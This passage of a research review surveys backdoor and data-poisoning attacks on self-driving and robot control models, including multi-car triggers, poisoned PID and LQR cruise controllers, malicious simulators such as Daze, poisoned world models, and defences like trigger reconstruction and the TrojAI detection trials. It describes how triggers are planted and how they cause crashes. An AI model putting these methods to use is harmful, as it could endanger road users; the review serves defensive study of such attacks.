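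With 10% of the data poisoned and the main training algorithm, the results depended on the road and the trigger. On easy roads, the poisoned model completed every ordinary drive and failed every drive in which two cars overtook it together. On hard roads, the trigger with a braking car caused failure in 56% of drives, compared with 21% when it was absent. (The paper's tables give different rewards for what appears to be the same hard-road setting, though the failure rate is 100% in each.)

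The evidence from other algorithms was weaker. A behavioural-cloning model on hard roads failed 31% of triggered drives and 35% of ordinary ones, so the trigger did not make failure more likely. A model trained with the BCQ algorithm failed 78% of triggered drives on the same roads, but poisoning also raised its failure rate on ordinary drives from zero to 37%, which a developer should notice.

At first, the poisoned models also reacted when only one car overtook. The model's observations of one passing car and of two are very similar, and nothing in the training data required different actions. The team added "patch trajectories", which are recordings of movements similar to the trigger that clearly fail the temporal-logic test, paired with correct driving. Turning left after a single car overtakes then increases the training error, which pushes the model to distinguish one car from two.

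Before this change, movements that resembled the trigger caused failure in 78% to 100% of drives, compared with 0% to 13% afterwards. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* measured this with the same vehicle set-ups that had produced the negative examples, so the lower figures may not apply to other movements that resemble the trigger. It did not include paths that only just fail the temporal-logic test in either the negative examples or the test cases. Testing the movements of one car at a time could miss a backdoor of this kind, so it would help to vary the movements of several cars at once.

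The researchers tried two defences. Smoothing the recorded paths before training cut the rate of failures caused by the braking backdoor from 100% to between 21% and 31%, but prevented none of those caused by the left-turn backdoor. A training method that limits the influence of each example and adds noise stopped neither backdoor.

All of these models received information about nearby vehicles directly from the simulator. On the road, a car's sensors would first have to detect and track both attackers, and errors at that stage could hide the trigger or produce a false one.

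### A backdoor in the cruise control

Poisoned data can also affect the feedback controller that carries out the car's plan, although it contains no neural network. In 2026, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl*, attacked two standard types. A PID controller calculates its command from the current error e, such as the difference between the actual and desired gap to the car ahead:

command = K_p × e + K_i × (sum of past errors) + K_d × (rate of change of e)

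Engineers often choose the three K values from recorded driving data. The other type, LQR, multiplies several measurements by fixed weights that minimise a combined measure of error and effort. Engineers can calculate those weights from recordings too.

Three numbers cannot store a rule about a billboard. The attack instead makes the controller overreact to a particular rhythm. A feedback system amplifies some frequencies more than others, as a swing goes higher when someone pushes it at the right moments. Engineers call the greatest amplification the H∞ norm:

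‖G‖∞ = max over ω of σ_max(G(ω))

Here G(ω) describes how the car responds to a disturbance that repeats at frequency ω, and σ_max is the largest factor by which the car can amplify that disturbance. The attack slightly changes the recordings to raise the peak of σ_max as far as possible while keeping the controller stable. Ordinary traffic causes little disturbance at the peak's frequency, so the car behaves well. The trigger is a vehicle ahead that speeds up and slows down at that frequency.

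The team tested adaptive cruise control in CARLA at speeds from 72 to 104 km/h. The attacker drove in front of an innocent car, whose ordinary cruise control passed the attacker's speed changes on to the victim behind it. The victim then hit the innocent car, and the attacker drove away undamaged. In one example, the victim was still braking when it should have been speeding up. It then accelerated to 100 km/h as the traffic ahead slowed, and hit the car in front at a relative speed of 19 km/h.

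The 100% crash rate applied only when the attacker's peak acceleration was between 3.5 and 5 m/s². At 5 m/s², a car gets from 0 to 100 km/h in under six seconds, so other drivers would probably notice someone repeatedly accelerating and braking that hard. With gentler manoeuvres, the crash rate was 33% for PID and 78% for LQR. Unpoisoned controllers never crashed. The rhythm did not have to be exact. Moderate random variation in the attacker's acceleration left the number of crashes unchanged, and stronger variation reduced it to about 60%.

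For lane keeping, the attacker places patches at regular intervals on the road, so that the measured position of the lane swings from side to side as the car drives over them. The team found the disturbance just large enough to bring an unpoisoned car to the lane marking, then applied it to poisoned cars. With a PID controller, the poisoned car crossed the marking by 62% of its width, or about 1.3 metres. With an LQR controller, it crossed by 43%, or 0.9 metres.

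Burbano and colleagues repeated the cruise-control attack in a laboratory with two small robots, one following the other at 1 metre per second. When the leading robot varied its speed by 0.25 metres per second, the follower hit it in half the trials. At 0.5 and 0.75 metres per second, the follower hit it every time, while a follower with a clean controller never did. Each level apparently had only 12 trials, and a change of 0.5 metres per second is half the robot's speed. Still, the backdoor worked with real motors and a real distance sensor, which no other experiment in this section attempted.

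The team also tested whether an existing tool, Acero, would find the backdoor. Acero searches automatically for manoeuvres by another vehicle that lead to a crash. It ran for more than 15 hours on each controller and found one crash in 30 runs with PID and none in 30 with LQR. At every step, Acero picks the action that brings the cars closest to a collision, whereas this attack requires the gap to grow first. The result therefore reflects Acero's search strategy more than the difficulty of finding the backdoor. An engineer with a model of the car could plot the controller's response at each frequency and look for an unexpected peak.

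Regularisation, the first of two defences, penalises large values when the controller is tuned. The table gives the poisoned controllers' peak amplification, converted from decibels.

| Function | Controller | No defence | Regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | PID | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| Cruise control | LQR | 5.2 times | 5.2 times |
| Lane keeping | PID | 2.5 times | 1.5 times |
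| Lane keeping | LQR | 1.9 times | 1.0 times |

For PID, the penalty directly pushes the three K values towards zero. For LQR, it acts on intermediate quantities, so the final weights can still produce a sharp peak. The table shows the best result over a wide range of penalties, but not how much the penalty worsens ordinary driving. This matters because a PID controller with all three values near zero would barely respond to anything.

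The second defence is for LQR and limits the peak itself. It looks for weights K that minimise the normal cost while satisfying

‖G‖∞ ≤ γ for every dataset within ε of the recorded one

where γ is the highest peak the engineer will accept, and ε is the most that an attacker could have changed any one number. That is an infinite number of conditions, but a result from control theory, the matrix S-lemma, turns them into a single one that standard software can handle. The guarantee holds as long as no change exceeds ε, which the engineer has to guess, and as long as a linear model describes the car well enough. The team reports that poisoned data no longer led to crashes in several simulations with this defence.

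### When other parts of the car overrule the model

In the cruise-control tests, the victim had no separate system to recognise the danger and brake. Most of the neural networks above also drove without anything to check their decisions. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) examined what such checks can do by attacking complete driving programs from a public CARLA competition, without changing the programs' code or settings. They used printed adversarial examples, called patches, and did not test backdoors.

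Patches on the road meant to stop the car worked against all three programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails. Patches meant to steer it off course failed against TCP and NEAT, even though they changed the output of the neural networks. Both networks predict waypoints, which a PID controller turns into steering. If the waypoints point too far away from the next GPS target, a rule discards them and the car steers towards the target instead.

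The researchers then replaced the network's predicted direction with a constant left turn. The car stayed in its lane with the GPS rules on, but left it when they switched the rules off. This experiment is the most relevant to backdoors because the result does not depend on why the network's output was wrong. The researchers calculate that the rules make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the test town.

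A backdoor that makes a network plan a hard left turn would probably fail in these programs on the same roads, however often it succeeds on the network alone. This is a reason to treat success rates measured on a network alone, such as those from MetaDrive, as an upper limit for a car with independent checks. The limit would not apply to every target action, because the rules compare the car's direction with its route. They did not block a patch that made the car stop, and they might also miss a backdoor that caused sudden braking. Nor would they prevent the car from accelerating towards a pedestrian on the route. Smaller steering errors might stay within the rules' tolerance.

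None of the backdoor studies above tested a poisoned model in a program with such rules, so how much protection the rules give can only be inferred. Wong and colleagues tested research programs from 2021 and 2022 that, as far as they know, nobody uses in deployed vehicles. A commercial car may have better safeguards, such as emergency braking with its own sensor, or different weaknesses. The safeguards also have to be trustworthy. NEAT still resisted the patch with the GPS rules switched off, and the researchers think its PID controller was the likely reason, but BADControl poisons that type of controller.

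## Tests with a malicious simulator

All of those tests used a trustworthy simulator. Rathbun and colleagues, who presented their Daze attack at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, instead assume that the attacker wrote the simulator.

### What the simulator's author controls

The attacker first builds a working simulator, so that developers will adopt it, and adds the attack before releasing it. Many robotics simulators, including MuJoCo and PyBullet, only receive an action and return the next state of the scene. The developer's own program calculates the reward from that state. The attacker therefore doesn't know what task the model is learning or how well it is doing, and has to decide at each step whether to interfere without knowing how the episode will end.

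Daze only requires a developer to download and use a simulator that occasionally shows the trigger and sometimes carries out a different action from the one the model chose. The attacker doesn't need to break into the training computer. A cloud company that runs training for other people could mount the same attack.

Not knowing the task limits the attacker. Rathbun and colleagues used the same pair of numbers, (1, 1), as the target action for two robots. It made one robot drive straight ahead, with both wheels at full speed, and the other drive at full speed with a full left turn. An attacker who writes a general robotics simulator can therefore choose the numbers but not always the manoeuvre. An attacker who writes a driving simulator can choose the manoeuvre too, because steering and throttle mean the same thing for every car in it.

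An attacker might also supply only part of the simulated world. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2026) describes an attack through third-party policies, ready-made models that developers include in their training. The attack reached a peak success rate above 90% with 3% of the data corrupted, again without access to the rewards.

### How a robot learns to drive into traffic

In the intersection task, two small wheeled robots represent cars. The robot in training starts on the south side. The other robot comes from the east, stops before the crossing for a random time, and then either drives straight across or turns right. The robot in training should wait until the other has crossed. It earns 200 points for reaching the far side, plus some for progress along the way. It loses 5 points for every step it spends in the intersection before the other robot has crossed, and 100 for a collision.

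Suppose the robot is waiting, as it should. The simulator behaves normally on most steps, but on about one in a hundred it adds a small plus-shaped object to the robot's view. The target action is to accelerate.

If the model ignores the plus sign and keeps waiting, the simulator sends random commands to the wheels for several steps. The robot may roll in front of the other one and lose 5 points a step, or hit it, losing 100 points and missing the 200 it would have earned by crossing. The developer's program calculates these penalties correctly from the robots' actual positions in the simulation.

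If the model chooses full speed when the plus sign appears, the robot doesn't move. The simulator instead returns the same moment without the plus sign, and the model chooses again. The model can then keep waiting, so it loses nothing by having chosen full speed.

Over two million steps, the model learns that full speed is the safe response to a plus sign, but full speed would not be safe on a real floor.

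### Success rates in simulation

The theorems behind Daze guarantee this result only for an ideal learner, so Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on models trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. They trained each model five times with different random seeds and averaged the results over 100 test runs. For comparison, they adapted two attacks that alter rewards, TrojDRL and SleeperNets, to continuous actions. The trigger appeared in 1% of training steps.

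| Task | Daze: attack success | TrojDRL: attack success | SleeperNets: attack success | Normal return, Daze / no poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (MuJoCo) | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 / 1,736 |
| Hopper (MuJoCo) | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 / 2,085 |
| Reacher (MuJoCo) | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 / −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 226.7 / 238.4 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 392.7 / 441.3 |

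Attack success here is the share of moments when the model, shown the trigger, chose an action close enough to the target. At the intersection, this required both wheel commands to be in the top tenth of their range. The 92.3% is therefore not a crash rate, although driving at full speed at the wrong moment would often cause a crash.

The poisoned intersection model's normal return was 11.7 points (5%) lower than the clean model's. This gap could easily be chance, since returns across the five poisoned runs had a standard deviation of 14.2. But a collision lowers the return by roughly 300 points, including the lost reward for crossing, so about four extra collisions per hundred crossings would also produce the gap. A developer who counted collisions might therefore worry more than one who looked only at the average return.

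SleeperNets had a higher attack success rate at the intersection, 99.8%, but its average normal return was only 158.6. Rathbun and colleagues conclude that this drop makes the attack easy to detect. However, the standard deviation was 137.7, which suggests that the five runs differed widely. Four runs with a return of 220 and one with −88 would give almost exactly the published average and standard deviation. If the runs were split roughly like that, a developer would have discarded the one bad model and trained another, and might well have accepted any of the other four. The average return would then overstate how easy SleeperNets is to detect.

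The MuJoCo tasks involve a two-legged runner, a one-legged hopper, and an arm that reaches for a point. The target action makes the runner and hopper fall over or stop. The trigger in these tasks was an extra number in the model's input, which is much easier to detect than an object in an image, so these results are weak evidence of whether a model would detect a real object. The poor results of the two rival attacks also call for some caution, because both were designed for short lists of actions. Rathbun and two of the other Daze researchers invented SleeperNets, so they presumably knew how to adapt it, but a better adaptation may exist. When the team trained the MuJoCo models with a different method, TD3, Daze succeeded at least 99.5% of the time.

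In four Atari games, where the model chooses from a short list of actions, the trigger was a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen that appeared in 0.3% of steps. Daze succeeded 97.6% to 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for SleeperNets in every game and 88.2% to 98.6% for TrojDRL. Daze nearly matched SleeperNets without seeing or changing a reward. Scores without the trigger ranged from 6% below those of unpoisoned models, in Pacman, to 26% above them, in Frogger. The researchers suggest that the periods of random actions may have made the models more robust. With five runs and such variable scores, the Frogger gain could also be luck.

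DQN, an older training method, was harder to attack. In Breakout, Daze succeeded 74.1% of the time with DQN, which rose to 90.1% when the trigger appeared in 1% of steps.

The poisoning rate doesn't include the steps in which the simulator put the model under random control. At the intersection, the trigger appeared in 1% of steps, and the model was under random control for another 2.3%. Out of two million steps, that is about 20,000 with the plus sign and 46,000 with random commands. In the other tasks, random control took up between 0.12% and 2.0% of steps. It generally became rarer as training went on, because the model had learned to obey. The early part of the training logs is therefore a better place to start looking for this attack.

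### From the simulator to the laboratory floor

Rathbun and colleagues then ran the poisoned models on real robots. They used two Turtlebots, knee-high research robots on wheels, for the intersection. The Waiter task used a larger robot, a Fetch, which had to carry a red ball on a plate to a table 3 metres away. Both models received depth images, in which each pixel records a distance instead of a colour. The trigger was a foam plus sign hung from the ceiling.

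Without the foam sign, the Turtlebot waited for the other robot and then crossed. In one filmed run with the sign, it began to stop, then drove on and crashed into the other robot. The Fetch delivered its ball when the sign was absent, but when the sign was present it immediately spun left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

The published velocity plots cover two runs for each task. At the intersection, the Turtlebot drove forward and hardly turned when the sign was present. The Fetch moved forward with and without the sign, so the difference was in its steering. These runs show that a backdoor planted by a simulator can work on a real machine with a real sensor. They don't give a success rate for the real robots, and the 92.3% comes from the simulator.

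The conditions also favoured the attack. The researchers made the real and simulated scenes nearly identical in size and surrounded both with flat walls, which kept background objects out of view. They varied the position, size and depth values of the plus sign during training so that the model would recognise the foam version. Real depth images were noisier than simulated ones, but this made little difference to the models' performance. A road has no walls to hide the background, and a car has to recognise things from much further away. The intersection was tiny by comparison. Judging by the reward for progress, the drive was about 2 metres long, if the program measured distance in metres and the clean model incurred few penalties.

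*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does report success rates on hardware, and they are a reason not to rely on simulated ones. The researchers trained a navigation model in the Gazebo simulator and ran it on a real TurtleBot3 with a camera and a lidar. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. The attacker did not tamper with the simulator, but trained the model directly towards the target action. The researchers' own attack worked in 83.5% of trials, and three older methods worked in 21.3% to 57.0%. SleeperNets, which had succeeded every time in the Atari games, had the lowest rate.

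Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lidar. An attacker can put a patch in front of the camera but can't control the lidar readings, so the model receives a different combination of inputs each time. Their method trains the model on many versions of the patch, and the success rate fell to 43.4% when they used a single version. They do not say in their account of the tests how many trials these percentages are based on. Their paper is dated January 2026, a month before the Daze paper, so Rathbun and colleagues may be wrong to believe that theirs was the first reinforcement learning backdoor to work on a real robot.

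### Why sabotage can look like good practice

A model trained on only one simple virtual street may fail on a real one. Developers therefore use domain randomization, which varies a simulator's images and physics. They may change textures and friction, add sensor noise, or disturb the model's actions so that it learns to recover. In this kind of training, it is normal for an image to contain an odd shape or for the robot to deviate from the model's commands for a few steps.

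Some of the malicious simulator's changes imitate real faults. In the Turtlebot experiment, bright objects caused the depth camera to return zeros for part of the image, so a simulator with the same defect would prepare a model better for the real camera. Developers also often run hundreds or thousands of simulations at once, far more than anyone could watch.

Randomization in an untampered simulator should not depend on how the model responds to one particular pattern. With Daze, the model loses control only after the pattern has appeared and the model has failed to take the target action. Rathbun and colleagues say that a detector would need to find this connection without raising too many false alarms, and they knew of no existing defence that applied directly. Methods that compare suspicious behaviour with clean training data don't help, because all the data come from the attacker's simulator.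 Tampering with rewards is easier to check, because a developer can calculate what each reward should have been.

For now, the researchers recommend simulators whose source code the developer can inspect, either open-source or built in-house. This is sensible, because a malicious simulator's code must contain an instruction that replaces the model's action with a random one, and another that decides when to do so. But the researchers themselves call code analysis "not infallible". A simulator with domain randomization contains legitimate instructions that look similar, so the reviewer has to understand what triggers them. The reviewer may also be reading different code from that used to build the installed program.

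Inspection is of much less use for a learned simulator, whose weights contain no readable instruction to find.

### A rider missing from the forecast

In June 2026, Shuai and colleagues poisoned VaViM, a video world model. VaViM is part of a driving system in which an action module, VaVAM, plans the car's waypoints. The poisoned clips trained VaViM to omit an oncoming delivery rider in yellow from the four frames it predicts, even though the rider appears in the four frames it receives.

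The table shows how often the forecast left out the rider (or, in the last row, the bicycle), how often the action module planned to keep going when the car should have slowed or stopped, and how often both happened in the same test. The trigger or its substitute was visible in all four input frames.

| Model and object | Missing from all four predicted frames | Unsafe plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
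| Unpoisoned, yellow rider | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned, yellow rider | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow rider | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| 5% poisoned, rider in blue | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

With 2.5% of the clips poisoned, the rider vanished from the forecast in 86.2% of tests, and with 5% poisoned, the rider vanished and the plan was unsafe in the same share of tests. The second measure is more relevant to road safety.

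The unpoisoned model lost the rider in almost one test in five. Poisoning 5% of the clips raised that rate by about 74 percentage points, to 92.5%. Halving the share of poisoned clips had little effect on the forecast but lowered the combined result from 86.2% to 70.0%.

The two control objects show that the backdoor responds mainly, but not only, to a rider in yellow. The poisoned model lost the rider in yellow in 92.5% of tests and the rider in blue in 34.2%. Shuai and colleagues inserted both riders into the same scenes with the same editing process, so traces of editing can't explain the difference, though they may explain some of the 34.2%. There are no figures for how often the unpoisoned model lost the rider in blue, so it is unclear how much of that rate the poisoning caused. If the poisoning caused much of it, tests with ordinary cyclists could expose the backdoor even if nobody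 thought to try a yellow jacket.

The combined rate for the 5% model fell from 86.2% to 64.8% in a looser test that included cases where the yellow rider appeared in only some of the input frames. A rider who has just come out from behind a van might therefore trigger the backdoor less reliably than one who has been in view longer.

The false forecast reaches the action module through VaViM's internal representation, the numbers that encode the observed scene and the predicted one. The action module receives these numbers and a route command, so it doesn't need the predicted images. It was trained on unaltered recordings of drives, in which the car usually kept going when the road ahead was clear. If the poisoned VaViM encodes a clear road where there is a rider, the action module responds as it would to a clear road. In one published example, the clean system steered left to avoid the rider,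 while the poisoned one planned to drive straight on.

The results for the unpoisoned system support this explanation. It made an unsafe plan in about two-thirds of the tests where the rider disappeared from its forecast through ordinary error, compared with about 6% of the tests where the rider remained. The correlation is strong, but it does not prove that losing the rider caused the unsafe plans, since a scene that is hard for the video model might also be hard for the action module.

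It is hard to tell how many tests the 92.5% is based on. Shuai and colleagues list 28 validation clips with the trigger for the 5% setting, but no whole number of clips out of 28 gives 92.5%. Most of the results for the yellow rider are consistent with 80 tests, but the 90.3% is not. If there were 80, the true rate behind the 92.5% could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 97%.

The definition of an unsafe plan is also rather crude. The researchers counted a plan as unsafe if it ended at least 1.0 units ahead of the car in a scene where the car should have given way. If the unit is the metre, even a plan to brake hard from 30 km/h would count as unsafe, because the car needs about 6 metres to stop. The comparison with the unpoisoned model is therefore more informative than the rate of unsafe plans.

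On ordinary clips, the poisoned models scored slightly better than the unpoisoned one for picture quality and planned trajectories, so a developer would have had no reason to suspect them. But no car was driven using these plans, and the rider existed only in edited images. The researchers tested one driving system, one camera and one trigger, and they don't claim the result extends to all others.

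A developer might also use a world model as a safety check that predicts what will happen if the car carries out a plan. The same error would then make the model approve the dangerous plan instead of merely suggesting it. In their survey of world-model security, Liu and colleagues recommend measuring how often such a checker wrongly predicts that an action is safe.

### Poisoned world models as training grounds

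The delivery-rider attack poisons a model that helps steer the car. A world model can also replace the simulator in training, and a backdoor in it can then pass into a controller the attacker has never seen.

Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, assume that the attacker publishes a ready-made world model and a developer trains a new controller inside it, using clean images and the developer's own reward. The attacker chooses one internal state that the controller will meet in normal training. In that state, the altered model predicts that the target action keeps everything stable and that any other action leads to an inescapable bad outcome, so the controller learns to take the target action there. When the trigger later appears, the world model converts any camera image into that same internal state.

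The incentive is much like the one in Daze, except that a predicted dead end replaces the random commands. In the strongest cases, the trigger controlled the action on every step. But success at the ordinary task fell to as little as about 75% of the clean level, which a developer with a baseline would probably notice. Moderate further training on clean data could leave the backdoor in place, and training heavy enough to remove it also badly damaged ordinary control. Riaño and colleagues used triggers added to the image or rendered by a simulator, and did not test a printed one.

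The attack in *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) preserved at least 98.8% of clean performance, but the attacker had an easier job because they knew the exact controller and released it together with the poisoned world model. The trigger was a magenta sphere, which the researchers call physical because it appears in the scene instead of being pasted onto the image, although every scene was simulated. They also trained the backdoor to stay active after the sphere was gone. That would matter on a road, where a car passes a roadside object in a few seconds. A developer who watched the model only while an object was in view could miss part of the effect.

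An attacker may not need to change the world model's weights. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, June 2026) considers a supplier of robot recordings who makes faint changes to the video frames. The recordings show safe behaviour, and a model trained on them directly would learn to behave safely. The changes take effect only when a developer feeds the frames to a world model as the starting point for simulated training. The world model's predictions then degrade badly unless the robot takes the action the attacker wants. The supplier must know the world model in detail, which is realistic if the developer uses a public one.

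The team tested this on a simple task where an agent must get past a wall to reach a goal. They altered 5% of the starting states and trained five policies with different seeds. When the trigger was present, these policies chose the target action far more often than unpoisoned ones and ran into a corner, but otherwise they solved the task equally well. The researchers call this the first backdoor planted in a reinforcement learning policy purely through the inputs to a world model. They say nobody has yet verified the method in a realistic training pipeline.

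They had less success with Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a large NVIDIA model that generates video from a starting image and a written instruction. They tried to make it show a robot arm doing something dangerous, such as putting a metal fork on a plate about to go in the microwave, when the instruction asked for something safe. With vague instructions and an unfamiliar camera position, this worked in 42% of videos on average across nine objects. With specific instructions and a camera position from the model's training, the average was 4%. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by writing precise instructions, but the supplier chooses the camera position.

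Rathbun and colleagues did not train a robot on these videos. The world model's videos still showed objects appearing from nowhere and arms gripping things in impossible ways, and the software meant to infer the robot's movements from the videos did not work on the new scenes.

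## Trials of detection and defence

A developer's options for dealing with a backdoor depend on whether they can inspect the training data, the simulator's code, the finished model, or the images that reach the model while the car is driving. The largest trials have involved finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme in which teams competed to tell poisoned models from clean ones. There is much less evidence for the other checks, and some are only recommendations.

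### Checking the training data

Outlier removal filters out training examples that do not resemble the rest. The developer trains a first model, passes every training example through it and records the features it computes. They then discard the examples whose features lie furthest from those of similar examples, and train a new model on the remaining data.

This works only if the poisoned examples are a small minority and look unusual to the first model. A picture of a dog with the features of a fish should stand out among other dogs, but a trigger made of several vehicle movements may not stand out. Yu and Liu's two detection methods failed to find such a trigger.

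Recorded driving has no classes to sort examples into, so a developer might instead compare each action with those recorded in similar scenes. This could expose a sharp right turn on a straight road, but not the red squares that Kalra and colleagues added to their racing images, because every recorded action was genuine. Removing outliers also discards useful data. Removing the most unusual 3% of 100,000 frames would delete 3,000, perhaps including the only ones that show a fallen tree or a person lying in the road.

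A provenance record lists the vehicle and sensor that produced each file, the people who labelled it and every later edit. If a supplier turns out to be dishonest, the developer can find that supplier's files, remove them and retrain. But the record cannot show whether an attacker tampered with a scene before it was filmed. In *Bait and Switch*, the developer's own car filmed the attacker's billboards and a human labelled every traffic light correctly, so even a perfect record would have contained nothing suspicious.

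A digital signature reveals changes made to a file after its publisher signs it. The publisher's software reduces the file to a short code, called a hash, and signs the hash with a secret key. After downloading the file, the developer recalculates the hash and checks it against the signature with the publisher's public key. The check fails if even a single pixel or weight has changed, but it does not detect poison that the publisher added before signing.

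Reese and colleagues recommend careful data sourcing and provenance checks as part of a layered defence. Their programme did little work on finding poisoned data, because many organisations buy or download models without seeing the training data.

### Checking a simulator

*Malice in Agentland* (2025) notes that developers can often examine software with established inspection tools, while training data and weights can carry subtle statistical changes that traditional detection misses. Rathbun and colleagues recommend code review as a precaution against Daze, but they did not test whether reviewers would find the attack. A fair test would give reviewers both clean and sabotaged simulators, all with domain randomization, and count missed attacks and false alarms.

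Reproducible builds address the risk that the installed program differs from the code under review. Several parties compile the same source code with the same tools and settings, then compare the results bit by bit. If they all match the developer's copy, that copy almost certainly came from the reviewed source. The method assumes that the compiler has not been tampered with and that at least one of the parties is honest. It cannot reveal malicious instructions that the reviewers overlooked, and it helps little with the weights of a learned component such as Cosmos Transfer1.

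A developer could also train two models for the same task in simulators written by unrelated teams, run both on the same recorded scenes and look for disagreements. If only one simulator is malicious, the models should disagree when the trigger appears. However, this works only if the test scenes contain the trigger, and clean models disagree too. If two clean models differed noticeably on 1% of frames, a million frames would produce 10,000 disagreements, which could hide the few, if any, caused by a trigger.

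Running both models in the car would remove the need to guess the trigger in advance, but it would require more computing power and a safe rule for what the car does when the models disagree. The Daze experiments did not test either version of this comparison, so its value against a malicious simulator is unproven.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Someone who downloads a finished model may have no data or simulator to examine. Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, uses the model itself to search for a pattern that would activate a backdoor.

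Take a network that sorts traffic signs into 43 classes. The defender picks a class, such as "speed limit", and looks for the smallest patch that makes the network give that answer for clean pictures of other signs. Let x be a clean picture, m a mask that marks which pixels the patch covers, and p the patch's pattern. The search minimises

(average error of f((1 − m)x + mp) for the chosen class) + λ × (size of m)

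where f is the network and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. The software calculates how each pixel of the patch affects this total, adjusts the patch slightly and repeats. The defender then does the same for the other 42 classes. In a clean network, it should take a fairly large patch to turn any sign into a speed limit. If the network has a backdoor with that target, a small patch is enough, because training has already created the shortcut. *Neural Cleanse*, an early version of this method from 2019, flags a network when one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest.

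The search can take a long time. If the trigger affects only one kind of sign, the defender has to search all 43 × 42 = 1,806 pairs of original and target classes. K-Arm, a method from one of the TrojAI teams, concentrates on the classes whose patches are shrinking fastest but occasionally returns to the others. It reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two older scanners. Returning to the other classes matters because, in one poisoned model, the attacker's class had a larger patch than many others until the fifth round of the search.

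Trigger reconstruction assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, so it has trouble with a colour filter over the whole image, or with several triggers that share a target. Clean models also cause false alarms, because a small patch can sometimes exploit a natural weakness. A method called Ex-Ray is meant to filter these out by checking whether the patch merely swaps the features that normally distinguish the two classes. It made several scanners more accurate. Other researchers in the programme showed that an attacker can design a backdoor to evade searches of this kind.

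### An output that is too easy to reach

A faster test examines only the network's weights for signs that it favours one output. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each class, and the network multiplies the features by a row to get that class's score. If a trigger is meant to make any sign register as a speed limit, the "speed limit" row has to produce a high score for a much wider range of features than the other rows do, and it tends to have unusually large positive weights.

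A TrojAI team at the University of California, San Diego, added up each row and applied Dixon's Q test, a standard check for a single outlier:

Q = (distance from the suspicious value to its nearest neighbour) / (distance from the smallest value to the largest)

Suppose the sums of five rows are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0. Then Q is 1.8 / 2.1, or 0.86. For five values drawn from a bell curve, Q exceeds 0.71 less than 5% of the time, so the defender would look more closely at the fifth class.

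The test needs no images and almost no computing time. However, it assumes that features are never negative, as in most common designs, and that the trigger works on every class. The test might miss a backdoor that affects only stop signs. Row sums also vary naturally between designs, so a defender gets better results by setting the threshold from a large collection of clean and poisoned models.

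### Why a steering angle is harder to scan

A steering network outputs a number instead of a class, so its last layer may have only one row. Dixon's test would then have no other rows to compare it with.

To reconstruct a trigger, the defender has to choose a target steering angle and decide how close the model's output must come to it. If steering runs from −1 to 1 and any output within 0.1 of the target counts, ten targets cover the whole range. Adding throttle, with the same range and tolerance, gives 100 combinations. A planned path of eight waypoints has 16 coordinates, and ten possible values for each would give 10¹⁶ combinations, though most would be paths no car could follow.

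Even with steering alone, a normal result is hard to define. A steering model should respond gradually to its input, so a small patch may cause a small turn even in a clean model. Neighbouring angles also need nearly the same patch. A defender testing a traffic-sign model can compare one suspicious class with 42 others, but a steering backdoor would appear as a dip in the curve that relates patch size to angle, and the defender does not know the curve's clean shape. A trusted model of the same design would provide it, but a developer who had one would have little need for the suspect model.

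The defender could divide the steering angles into a few classes, such as left, straight and right, and use an ordinary scanner. A slight turn might then count as "straight", although even a small error can take a car out of its lane within seconds.

### The TrojAI tests

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started work on TrojAI in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and several partners ran the tests and trained 19,264 models, about half with backdoors. In each round, research teams received labelled examples, built a detector and submitted it as software. NIST ran each detector offline on hidden models, so nobody could solve the problem by hand. It kept another set of models to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test.

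For the early image rounds, the testers combined traffic signs with photographs of street scenes and used coloured polygons as triggers. Some backdoors activated only if the polygon was on the right class of sign, in the right place or in the right colour. Others activated when a filter changed the colour of the whole image. In later rounds, the models located several objects in a scene, and a trigger could make them delete, add, move or relabel an object. One trigger was in the middle of a roundabout, where it could have been mistaken for public art.

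The main metric eventually became the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing has an average AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

| Round | Task | Best AUC | Other teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 0.91 | – |
| August 2020 | Classifying images | 0.91 | 0.88, 0.71 |
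| December 2020 | Classifying images | 0.92 | 0.91, 0.65 |
| February 2021 | Classifying images | 0.93 | 0.90, 0.61 |
| September 2022 | Classifying street signs | 0.86 | – |
| August 2022 | Detecting objects | 0.96 | – |
| February 2023 | Detecting objects | 0.93 | – |
| July 2023 | Crossing a grid with lava | 1.00 | – |
| August 2023 | Crossing a grid with random lava | 1.00 | – |

These scores come from the report's chapter on trigger reconstruction, which lists 17 rounds and leaves out many others. The differences between the leading teams are small. The August 2020 round had only 144 test models, so the difference between 0.91 and 0.88 could easily be due to chance.

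Detectors in the object-detection rounds had ten minutes per model, but several existing scanners would have needed about 50 hours. A method called ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most suspicious pairs of classes and the most responsive parts of the image.

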